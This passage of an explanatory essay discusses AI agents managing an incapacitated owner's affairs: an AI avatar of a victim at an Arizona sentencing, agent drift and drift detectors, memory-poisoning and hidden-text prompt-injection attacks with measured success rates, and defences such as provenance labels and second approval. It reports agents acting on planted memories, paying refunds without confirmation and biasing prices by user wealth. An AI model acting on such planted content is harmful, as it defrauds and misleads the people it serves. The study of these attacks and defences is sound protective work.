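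### Christopher Pelkey's avatar in court

Mourners knew the person and can object when a replica gets something wrong. But a replica can also address strangers who have to make a decision, as happened in Arizona.

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, at a red light in Chandler. Pelkey had got out of his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's car, according to an Associated Press report in the Copper Courier. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) says the first jury's guilty verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

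Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spent two years listing what she would say at the sentencing, but got stuck when she sat down to write it. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* quotes her as saying she "couldn't help hear his voice in my head". So she wrote a script for him, and the family used AI to make a video of his likeness speaking her words.

The hearing took place on 1 May 2025. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reported that nearly 50 people had sent written statements and ten spoke. Then Wales played the video. The avatar began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also contained real footage of Pelkey, and the avatar called the whole video "a true representation" of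 who he had been.

The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness "genuine" and said it reflected the character he had heard about that day. He also said he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". Lang then imposed ten and a half years, the maximum available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. According to the appeal ruling, the defence had asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine, although *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing* (Pereira, 2025) gives the prosecution's request as nine and a half. Lang acknowledged that his sentence exceeded the prosecution's request.

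The judge gave a harsher sentence than the prosecution wanted after seeing the video's message of forgiveness. Nobody can say what sentence he would have given without the video, but forgiveness can make a victim more admirable and his death harder to excuse. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales said she had meant the video to sway the judge. She also said that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned it only once, though the ruling's excerpt of his remarks refers to it several times.

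Horcasitas's lawyer filed notice of appeal within hours. Because the defence had not objected to the video at the hearing, the appeal court would intervene only for a fundamental error. Horcasitas argued that the lifelike recreation gave imagined statements undue emotional weight and a false air of authority. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family replied that the video was clearly the work of Pelkey's sister and no different from other videos shown at sentencings. The state added that Wales had been close to her brother, and that the script was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother had read out in court.

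On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. In an earlier case, the Arizona Supreme Court had allowed emotional photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs recorded something that had happened, but the appeals judges wrote that the AI video showed Pelkey and his thoughts in a depiction "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" and presented her words as coming directly from him. They allowed the genuine footage but objected that the avatar erased the "interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim said. The avatar had disclosed that it was artificial, but Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the disclosure did not correct the false attribution.

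As of early October, Horcasitas was waiting to be resentenced after the appeal, and the hearing had no firm date. Gault reports that the same judge will preside and that Wales is ready to read the script aloud herself, which she said would change the delivery method but not Chris's sentiment.

Her plan changes only what the court objected to. The words will be the same, and no more or less accurate, but the judge will see a grieving sister giving her opinion of her brother and can allow that she may be wrong. Wales fairly points out that families have always tried to convey what a dead person was like, and that photographs also once seemed new and suspicious in court. But the Colorado study gives some support to the judges' distrust of disclaimers. If people call a replica "grandpa" just after it has introduced itself as a narrator, a disclaimer at the start of a video may do little to stop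 viewers from taking the words as the dead man's own.

### What could show that the words were Pelkey's

Wales wrote the avatar's words, so they were not literally her brother's. There is some evidence, though, that he would have forgiven Horcasitas. His own written statement apparently pointed that way, as did relatives' and friends' descriptions of his character. The avatar's message was also gentler than the family's own, as the judge noted that they had demanded the maximum sentence. This suggests that Wales was not simply attributing her own wishes to her brother.

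All of this supports the claim that Pelkey was a forgiving man, but many forgiving people have limits, and he might not have forgiven the person who killed him. Something he had said about a similar killing would be better evidence, as would separate predictions from people who knew him well, made before any of them had seen the script. If nine out of ten expected him to forgive, that would be much stronger evidence than one sister's belief, although mourners who have spent years praising a man to each other may share the same mistakes. Relatives correctly predict patients' treatment choices only about two-thirds of the time, and patients can confirm those choices.

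Ten identical predictions would justify a relative in saying, "We all think he would have forgiven you, and here is why," but even that much agreement would not justify the avatar's exact sentences. A listener could ask the relative about those reasons, whereas a defence lawyer could not usefully question an avatar reading a script.

A person who wants to speak for herself after death can avoid most of these problems by recording a message. Ana could tell her brother on video that she had forgiven him for the missed birthday, or leave it out if she had not. But he could not ask the recording a follow-up question and get an answer, as he could with a replica.

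## How an agent drifts and how drift is detected

Even if nobody edits Ana's page of instructions, her agent's behaviour can drift as its conversations get longer and its stored memories accumulate, or if the company that supplies its language model replaces the model. The agent can also fail Ana by behaving as before when circumstances have changed. Ana might have noticed something odd in a weekly summary, but her brother has never worked with the agent, so he needs another way to detect these problems.

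### Long contexts and lost instructions

A model's *context* is all the text it reads before it answers, including its instructions and the record of what has happened so far. After months of tenants' messages and repair quotes, Ana's page is a tiny part of that text, and the rest can lead the agent to depart from what the page says.

Instructions can lose influence quickly. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. AI judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, although the student's description was still in the context. Sending the whole description again slowed the later decline by 35–38%. Correcting the specific behaviour that had faded slowed it by 87%, but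 no method tested stopped it. Collecting rent is closer to a model's usual manner than playing a distracted student, so Ana's agent would probably drift less.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measured drift in real work. Their main test used one long programming session, with 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps by the agent. At 12 points they copied the session, asked the copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded it so that the questions could not affect the original. They also asked each model the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 is the reserved manner of a standard assistant ("I don't have preferences"). For model M at point *t*, with *n* questions, the *drift gap* is

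Δ(t, M) = (1/n) Σ (score after filler − score after the real session)

If answers average 2.8 after filler and 2.2 after the session, the gap is 0.6. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its gap.

When a context gets too long, agent software often replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Compaction did not reliably restore the original behaviour. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average gap changed by only −0.03. Drift was already present at the first measurement in each session and later declined slightly, so restarting Ana's agent now and then might help only briefly.

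These results are more about an agent's manner than its decisions. An agent that says it likes Python may still pay every bill correctly, and models continued a task better when they had its real history. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When five AI judges scored answers from the larger set of sessions, their average scores disagreed on the direction of the gap, although measures that used no judge also found a shift. Newer models still differ widely. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

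*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested goals directly in simulated stock trading. Recent models kept trying to maximise profit under pressure, but often abandoned that goal after reading the records of weaker agents that had already drifted. An earlier *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift suggests a reason: agents copy patterns in the preceding text more readily as the context grows. A better model that takes over Ana's flats might therefore repeat the mistakes that fill its predecessor's log.

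Instructions can also disappear through a software fault. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an always-on agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5. One day the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had sent the description of Paul when a session started but not when it resumed. The agent could still read about Paul in the conversation history.

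In a reconstruction, agents that had lost the description failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by treating the user's message as meant for somebody else. Agents that received the description every time did not fail in any of 20 sessions. Contradicting an agent sometimes restored normal conversation, but the agent could still have lost its assigned identity. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 apparently recovered agents whom the user was talking to, only one answered as Paul, and the others answered as Claude, the model's default identity. All 17 agents that had kept the description answered as Paul.

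Whether the agent kept speaking as Paul depended largely on what happened just after the description disappeared. A lively exchange with a person kept it speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions, but it stopped in all ten sessions where it received a single "heartbeat", an automatic prompt to check for work. While Ana is in a coma, her agent receives many automatic messages and none from her. The experiments covered one model and did not test whether losing an identity changes an agent's decisions. But Ana's page may reach the model in the same way as Paul's description did, so her brother should make sure that the software sends it every time.

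### Memories applied where they do not belong

Ana once told her agent that she always takes the cheapest flight. If the agent records this as "prefers the cheapest option", it may hire the cheapest electrician without checking his licence.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this kind of mistake in 105 invented work scenarios. In each one, an agent had to choose settings for a software tool. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels should not lead the agent to choose a quick check over a thorough one before it merges a large product catalogue. The researchers ran each scenario with no personal memories, with neutral ones, and with memories that all showed a trait such as thrift or impatience. They then calculated

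degradation rate = critical settings that changed for the worse / all critical settings

where "for the worse" means compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, the rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones.

These mistakes happen partly because memory software often drops the circumstances of a remark and keeps the preference as a general rule. The model then has no record that Ana was talking about flights. But models also made these mistakes when they were given the full circumstances. In one open model, the biased memories shifted the internal activations in the same direction as an explicit order to be thrifty or impatient. Shifting the activations back corrected 49 of 66 bad settings. Dabas and colleagues suspect that developers reward models for using personal information and rarely penalise them for using it in the wrong place.

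Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 it had with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory from these scenarios, but in a harder test it kept only 61% of the relevant memories. A program rewrote the scenarios several times to produce as much drift as possible, so the rates don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Relevant memories are also harder to identify in Ana's case, because her thrift sometimes does apply to the flats. For example, an agent choosing an electrician can learn from how she chose her last plumber, but not from how she books flights.

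An agent may also keep a description of its role in a file that users, other agents or automatic processes can edit. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes such a system and acknowledges that the system cannot detect when edits have changed the role. The agent should be able to read Ana's page but not change it.

### Replacement of the underlying model

A company can change a model, or the hidden instructions and filters around it, without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All of them offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how customers could stay on a fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering is the one described in its safety reports. DeepSeek, for instance, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it more than once.

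The effect of such changes varies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that two ChatGPT models, used through the same interface, handled personal conversations very differently in mid-August and early October. Vasilyev (2026) found smaller changes in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. He asked five chatbot set-ups to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. For four of the five, scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. Scores from different chatbots on the same day usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so switching chatbots typically changed a score more than waiting 25 days did.

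Even so, Vasilyev identified three changes in the services that left little or no trace in the interface. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its scores shifted on exactly those days. Ana's brother could easily miss a change like that if he only read the agent's letters.

### Unchanged behaviour in a changed world

Each January, Ana raised the rent in line with an official price index, which was rising by about 2% a year. The January she is in a coma, the index is up 9%. The agent follows the index as usual, and a reliable tenant gives notice. Ana wanted to keep reliable tenants and might well have settled for a smaller increase.

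Strictly speaking, this is not drift, because the agent did what it had always done. A test that compares the agent with its past behaviour would not detect the problem. A better safeguard is to list the facts that Ana took for granted, such as an index rising by less than 4%, and instruct the agent to ask her brother when one stops being true.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detector is a set of *probe questions* that someone asks again at intervals. If the answers are free text, software can turn each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *SPASM* (2026) then calculates

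drift at time t = cosine distance (embedding of answer at time t, embedding of first answer)

which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. But "I would waive the debt" and "I would not waive the debt" can have similar embeddings, so for Ana's agent it is safer to count changed decisions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how precise such probes are. Two small open models answered 30 questions on each of two traits, with six wordings per question. Two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on one of these traits, so a change of that size may be noise. Most of this noise came from the tested model, so adding questions helps more than finding a better AI judge. Reliably detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

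Step-by-step reasoning can hide drift from test questions. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest about as often as a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. An overseer should test an agent with reasoning on and off, since a company may shorten or switch off reasoning to save money.

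The probes also need a fixed point of comparison. If Ana's brother only compares each month's results with those of the month before, a change of two decisions a month never looks alarming, yet after a year 24 decisions could be different. He can avoid this by comparing every month's results with the *sealed baseline* that the notary has kept since before the accident.

A *text-based drift score* needs no test questions. The version that Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes compares each message from the user with example sentences of good and bad behaviour:

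drift score = average similarity to the 3 closest good examples − average similarity to the 3 closest bad examples

The averages are weighted, and a score below −0.032 triggers a warning. General maxims worked hardly better than guessing as examples, while sentences about concrete actions worked much better. For Ana, "I offer instalments to a tenant who has lost her job" would therefore be more useful than "be fair". The larger problem is that the program scores the user's messages, and Ana no longer sends any. Someone could score the agent's outgoing letters instead, but Wang did not test that.

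Other detectors read the model's activations, the internal numbers that steering alters. To build a *persona vector*, engineers record the average activations when a model shows a trait and when it does not, and subtract one from the other. The result is a direction *d*. If *h* is the model's average activation on a fixed set of prompts, then

reading = (h now − h at the start) · d

shows how far the model has moved towards the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes a similar reading, along a direction that represents normal assistant behaviour, as a live measure of drift.

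In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested such readings on 468 snapshots of four open models during training. In 217 of the snapshots, the model had become dangerous. One monitor used a single persona vector for "evil", and another combined seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking.

| Detector | Input | Output | Reported errors | Access needed |
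|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes (Kaplan) | Answers to fixed questions before and after | Change in percentage points | Misses one in five changes of about 3–11 points, with about 5% false alarms | Permission to question the model |
| Text-based score (Wang) | User's messages and example sentences | Aligned, neutral or warning | Ranks a bad message below a good one 92% of the time, on a test also used for tuning | The messages |
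| Persona vector (Nghiem and colleagues) | Activations | Predicted rate of harmful answers | Misses 3.7%, false alarms 25.5% | The model's internals |
| Seven-trait monitor (Nghiem and colleagues) | Activations | Predicted rate of harmful answers | Misses 1.8%, false alarms 2.0% | The model's internals |

The 92% is probably too high for new messages. Wang reports 83% on a separate test in the abstract, but the section on that test only says that the figures will be provided later.

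With monthly checks, a 25.5% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a year. The seven-trait monitor looks much better, but only on models like those used to calibrate it. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous snapshot, and it still missed 16.4% after recalibration. Kaplan also found that training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful advice, so an activation reading can react strongly to a harmless change. Customers of closed models cannot use these detectors because the companies do not give them access to the activations.

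### A monthly check for Ana's agent

Ten of the 60 cases in the notary's sealed file are high-stakes. Her brother reads the agent's new answers to those one by one, because a single change could matter. The other 50 are routine, so he can just count the answers that changed.

Each month he copies the agent with its current memory, blocks the copy from paying or writing to anyone, and gives it the 50 cases. He then counts the decisions that differ from the baseline and deletes the copy, as Ding and colleagues did. He keeps the cases in the same order every time. In Vasilyev's experiment, scores differed more between consecutive days than within a day, most likely because the order of the items had changed.

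Some answers will differ by chance. Kaplan cites a 2024 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed with their own earlier answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If Ana's agent does so 7% of the time, and each case varies independently, the expected number of changes is

50 × 0.07 = 3.5

with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 1.8. Her brother can now choose an alarm threshold:

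| Alarm if at least this many decisions differ | Chance of a false alarm each month | False alarms expected per year | Chance of an alarm if the agent now differs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 90% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 0.26 | 81% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 0.09 | 69% |

A threshold of eight is a reasonable compromise, with about one false alarm every four years. But it often misses smaller changes. If the agent now differs 12% of the time, the alarm goes off in only about one month in four. If the agent normally disagrees with itself only 2.8% of the time, a threshold of five is enough to keep false alarms to 1.3% a month. Someone should therefore measure the agent's ordinary variation by running the 50 cases several times before Ana's absence begins.

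After an alarm, her brother can repeat the test the same day. Two false alarms in a row would happen about once in 2,000 checks if the runs were independent. They are not entirely independent, because the agent will differ nearly every time from a sealed answer that was itself a fluke. Requiring two alarms also lowers the chance of catching an agent that differs 20% of the time, from 81% to about 66%.

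He should also look at which decisions changed. If all five cases about late rent switched from instalments to full payment, the total could stay below eight, but the tenants would notice a great difference. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a change to a component should trigger a new evaluation, so he should also run the check whenever the company announces a new model, without waiting for the end of the month.

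### What an overseer may approve

Suppose the company replaces the model and nine of the 50 decisions change, which sets off the alarm. The sealed file also contains Ana's own answers, and the old agent disagreed with her on eight cases. The new agent agrees with her on six of those eight but disagrees on three that the old one got right. It matches her on 45 cases instead of 42, so the drift may have made the agent slightly more faithful to her.

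For new situations, there is no such answer to consult. If the agent starts forgiving a seriously ill tenant's debts, probes might show that it has become more lenient, but not whether Ana would have been lenient too. Her brother has to judge that from what he knows of her.

Her page allows him to update names and amounts but not purposes. He may raise the 800-euro repair limit when prices rise, but he may not redirect the donations to a cause he prefers. He may also undo drift by deleting a misapplied memory or making the software send her page again.

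Ana should have covered a change of model separately, because a new model is neither a name nor an amount. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) distinguishes moving an agent to a new model from changing its identity or copying it, and requires rules on who may authorise the successor. Ana could have let her brother approve a new model if it passed the 20 cases she withheld for this purpose. Twenty cases would reveal only a large decline, so he should also keep the old version available for a while if the company allows it.

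As her heir, he stands to inherit more if the agent drifts towards smaller donations, so he should not have the last word on that drift. He could accept it just by ignoring the alarm, and every alarm should therefore also go to the notary.

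## How an agent can be manipulated and how it can be protected

Ana's agent could drift towards smaller donations by accident, but her brother could also try to push it that way by writing to it. Tenants, contractors and strangers can write to it too. While Ana is in a coma, one false message that the agent accepts can affect its decisions for months.

### Who gains from misleading the agent

Heirs gain when the agent spends less, so they have a reason to mislead it. For example, Ana's brother could tell it that she had been planning to stop giving to charity, or report her death while she is still alive.

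Sellers gain when the agent pays more. A plumber who finds out that it approves repairs of up to 800 euros can, without lying, charge 790 for a job worth 400.

Outside attackers want money or private information. One could pose as Clearwell, write to the agent with new bank details, and collect the next donation.

The company that runs the agent can manipulate it without tricking it, because the company controls the model and its hidden instructions. The company could, for example, make the agent favour an insurer that pays the company a commission.

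Ana's brother and the provider are the hardest to guard against, because he is also her overseer and the provider operates most of the safeguards. The law may forbid them from manipulating the agent, but it is little help until somebody notices the manipulation.

### How memory poisoning works

*Memory poisoning* means planting false or hostile content in an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. It has three stages. First, the agent stores a note based on outside content, such as the email about Clearwell's new account. Weeks later, when a donation is due, the software retrieves the note because it concerns Clearwell. The agent then acts on the note by paying the attacker. By then the email may be gone from the agent's context, and the note looks like long-established information.

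The attack fails if any stage fails, so its overall chance of success is

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage for six models. They hid the hostile content in ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, and checked whether the system stored a false memory about the user. Then they started a new session without the document. The table covers false memories meant to change an agent's actions, in tests where a separate program managed the memory and the later request was on a related subject. The last column is the product of the other three.

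| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the stages together, between 3% and 66% of attacks succeeded. For unrelated requests, at most 5% succeeded, so a false memory about Clearwell is dangerous mainly when a donation is due. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well because it rarely stored the false memory, but once it had one, it acted on it more than half the time.

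An agent's vulnerability to planted instructions depends on its memory software as well as its model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that both ran on GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted instructions, and 17% of those influenced a later session. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, which makes it more useful over long periods but also easier to poison.

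Other tests also found high success rates for attacks on agents' memories. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent hostile emails and calendar invitations to five kinds of agent. The agents stored about 98% of them, and the planted memories took effect about 60% of the time on average. In *MemPoison* (2026), false memories corrupted 55–67% of the responses of ten undefended agents.

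However, high storage rates can exaggerate the danger. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted message through a series of later tasks. Four of the five memory systems tested stored the message about 98% of the time or more, but across all five it influenced only 8–21% of later tasks. Tailoring the message to each system raised this to 9–46%. In a setting that was harder for the attacker, with tasks from several domains and a memory already full of ordinary conversations, the message influenced at most about 5% of tasks.

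Ana's agent has two years of ordinary history, which should dilute a planted memory in the same way. But it also has many months in which it could make a mistake. In the memory system with the 5% rate, the planted message still took effect at least once in 45% of the series.

An agent that tries to do what Ana would have done treats her habits as evidence of her wishes, so false records of those habits can mislead it. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with real email and a payment service in test mode. In one case, they planted a false record that the owner regularly issued refunds. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent paid them without asking for confirmation, although it had asked before the record was planted. Across 12 scenarios and four models, tampering with the agent's stored files raised the rate of harmful actions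 from 25% to between 64% and 74%, depending on the kind of file.

### Recommendations that depend on the user's wealth

An agent can also work against its user when nobody has planted anything. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, created 32 imaginary users who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. All of them made equally neutral requests, such as asking for a flight to a meeting in Chicago. Thirteen models could look up the user's profile or read their emails, and then recommended five of 200 options. The researchers ran about 325,000 trials on flights, health insurance and graduate programmes, and calculated

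gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poor users

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with reliable data. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, with gaps of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. Personal information raised the price of recommended flights by $85 on average for wealthy users and lowered it by only $51 for poor users.

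A wealthy traveller may prefer a better seat, so the gap alone does not prove the agents did anything wrong. The test was more revealing when users asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap shrank to $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned weighing anything besides price. A numerical price limit worked better than the word "cheapest" and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

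Hiding the user's finances also removed most of the gap, but hiding other facts did not and could even widen it. Hiding people's jobs from GPT-5.5 raised its insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, probably because the model relied more on the remaining financial information. The researchers did not test a direct instruction to ignore wealth.

Nothing in the study suggests that the providers intended this, but a provider that earned commission would have little reason to fix it. Ana's agent needs her bank records to collect the rent, so she cannot completely hide her finances from it. She could give a separate program a maximum price and have it choose the buildings insurance without seeing her balance.

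### Andy Hall's voting delegate

A voting agent has to read the proposal it votes on, which is written by someone who wants a particular result. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes how Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford and the Hoover Institution, tested this with his own AI delegate. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a statement of his views on how companies should be run and asked it how he should vote on a shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons he recognised as his own.

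Hall then added text to the proposal where human readers would not see it. This text called the proposal a routine request for transparency and falsely claimed that large investors supported it. The delegate now recommended voting yes, although neither Hall's views nor what the proposal would require of Microsoft had changed.

Hall also built a delegate that imitated ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on votes. It agreed with the firm on over 90% of 35 real proposals and was harder to sway. But it reversed its recommendation on a Disney proposal after he added a section claiming that investors considered the subject a priority.

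Hall went looking for these two reversals, so they do not show how often such tricks work. But they suggest a simple check. Before Ana's agent votes on insulating her building, someone can delete every claim about who supports the proposal and run the agent again. If its vote changes, it was probably relying on those claims rather than on the insulation's cost and effects.

### Protecting the directive and the memory

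One protection is to lock Ana's page so that no conversation can edit it. Wang and colleagues tried a weaker version, telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing the files that held its memory and its description of itself. The success rate of planted changes fell from 87% to 5%, but the success rate of legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to 13% or less, because the agent could not tell the two apart.

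That drawback is acceptable for the page, because the software can lock the purposes and keep the names and amounts, which her brother may update, in a separate file. Locking would not work for the memory, which has to accept new facts, such as a new tenant's phone number. Even when the page is locked, the agent may not follow it. When Wang and colleagues added safety rules to the instructions of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average success rate of attacks fell only from 88% to 60%.

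The agent should also record the source of every memory, such as Ana, the bank, a tenant or an unknown sender. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a system that took the source into account cut the success rate of poisoning attacks from about 80% to zero, although attackers who could forge the source still succeeded some of the time.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) found that this protection can greatly reduce an agent's accuracy. In the attack, plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists on a user's music account, made up 1.2% of the agent's memory. Accuracy on questions that relied on the memory fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false statements, because their only fault was that they were untrue.

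Ranking memories by source made no detectable difference at the system's normal setting. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most outside content was harmless. But accuracy fell to 4% when the correct answers came from outside, because the ranking shut out all outside content. During the coma, nearly all of the agent's news comes from outside, such as tenants' reports of leaks and Clearwell's announcement that it has stopped drilling. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited share of the retrieved memories for outside content, but has not built this.

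*Separate permissions for reading and writing* prevent the part of the agent that reads a stranger's email from saving anything to memory by itself. Torres and colleagues tested a related design that runs one check before the agent saves a memory and another before it uses one. The strictest version reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to under 12% on three of four models and to 20% on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

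The attackers in that test did not know about the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a different defence, a set of protective instructions that cut storage of false memories on Kimi K2.6 to 6%. When they let their attack adapt to those instructions, storage rose to 65%.

### Limits, delays, approvals and logs

If a false memory gets through, other safeguards can still limit the damage. *Spending limits* need to cover totals as well as single payments. Without a limit on the total, a dishonest plumber could send a 790-euro bill every week and collect 27,650 euros over 35 weeks, roughly the length of Ana's coma. A limit of 1,000 euros a month on repairs would keep the loss to about 8,000 euros, but it could also leave a real emergency repair unpaid until somebody approved an exception.

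*Delays on large actions* let people object, but only if they read the notice in time. Suppose Ana's brother has a one-in-five chance of checking his messages on any given day. A three-day delay gives him a 49% chance of seeing the notice before the agent acts, and a seven-day delay gives him a 79% chance. A week's delay is harmless for a donation to a new account but too long for repairing a broken boiler in January, so the length should depend on the harm that waiting would do.

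*Second approval* is the protection with the strongest test results. When an agent summarises a memory in its own words, the summary can hide where the memory came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) addresses this problem with a design in which the summary keeps the label of its least trusted source. If such a memory influences a payment, the payment goes ahead only when two independent trusted sources confirm the payee or the user approves that exact payment. In tests on eight models, no attack succeeded and legitimate tasks still worked. Attacks that disguised their source had succeeded against existing defences up to 68% of the time.

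For Clearwell's supposed new account, the two sources could be the charity register and the bank. Her brother or the notary would have to give any approval the design requires from the user. The design also depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over her brother's email account, the system will treat the attacker's messages as trusted, which is one reason to require two sources. The sources must also be independent of each other. Her brother and his wife would not count as independent, because they both gain if the donations stop.

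*Logs held by someone with no stake* help people discover what went wrong. Louck uses a log in which each entry includes a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone later alters an entry, the codes no longer match. This adds very little computing work. But a provider that holds the whole log could rewrite it from the beginning and recalculate every code, so the provider should send the latest code to the notary each week. She can then detect a rewritten log.

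### A genuine letter that misleads

Suppose Ana's brother finds a letter she wrote to him three years before the accident, after a tenant moved out owing four months' rent. "I was a fool to be patient," she wrote. "Next time I want every euro." The brother, who would inherit more if rent were collected more strictly, gives the letter to the agent while it is still deciding what to do about the tenant who is two months behind.

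The letter passes every check, even though Ana's brother chose it from the 20 she wrote him about the flats. The notary confirms the handwriting, so the recorded source is Ana. The letter contains no hidden instructions and does not alter her page, and the log records it accurately.

A simple calculation shows how much his choice matters. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana would insist on full payment, and that each of her letters has a 20% chance of containing such a harsh remark if she would insist and 10% if she would not. For simplicity, treat the letters as independent.

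| What the agent learns | Probability that Ana would insist on full payment |
|---|---|
| A letter picked at random is harsh | 67% |
| Her brother searched all 20 and produced a harsh one | 53% |
| Exactly one of the 20 letters is harsh | 18% |

If the agent treats the letter as a random sample, it becomes much more confident that Ana would be strict. If it takes into account that her brother searched 20 letters to find this one, the letter barely changes its estimate, because 20 letters would probably include a harsh one whether she would be strict or lenient. If it sees all 20 and the other 19 are mild, the letters together suggest she would be lenient.

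The agent should therefore record who supplied a document as well as who wrote it. The notary can ask for the whole correspondence or choose letters from it at random. She can also add the letter to a copy of the agent and run the sealed test cases. If all the decisions about late rent switch to full payment, she will know before the real agent uses the letter how much depends on this one document.

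Asking for everything has a drawback too, because the other 19 letters may contain things Ana told only her brother. The notary could read them and pass on only what concerns late rent, but then the agent would depend on the notary's selection. The tenant may have kept a kind message from Ana, which would also be selective.

Ignoring the letter altogether would also be a mistake, because Ana may have become stricter after losing four months' rent. Her later decisions are the best evidence of whether she did, and she insisted on full payment in only one of her five late-rent cases. If her brother has thrown the other letters away, those five decisions should count for more than the one letter he kept.

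## Who has legal authority over the agent

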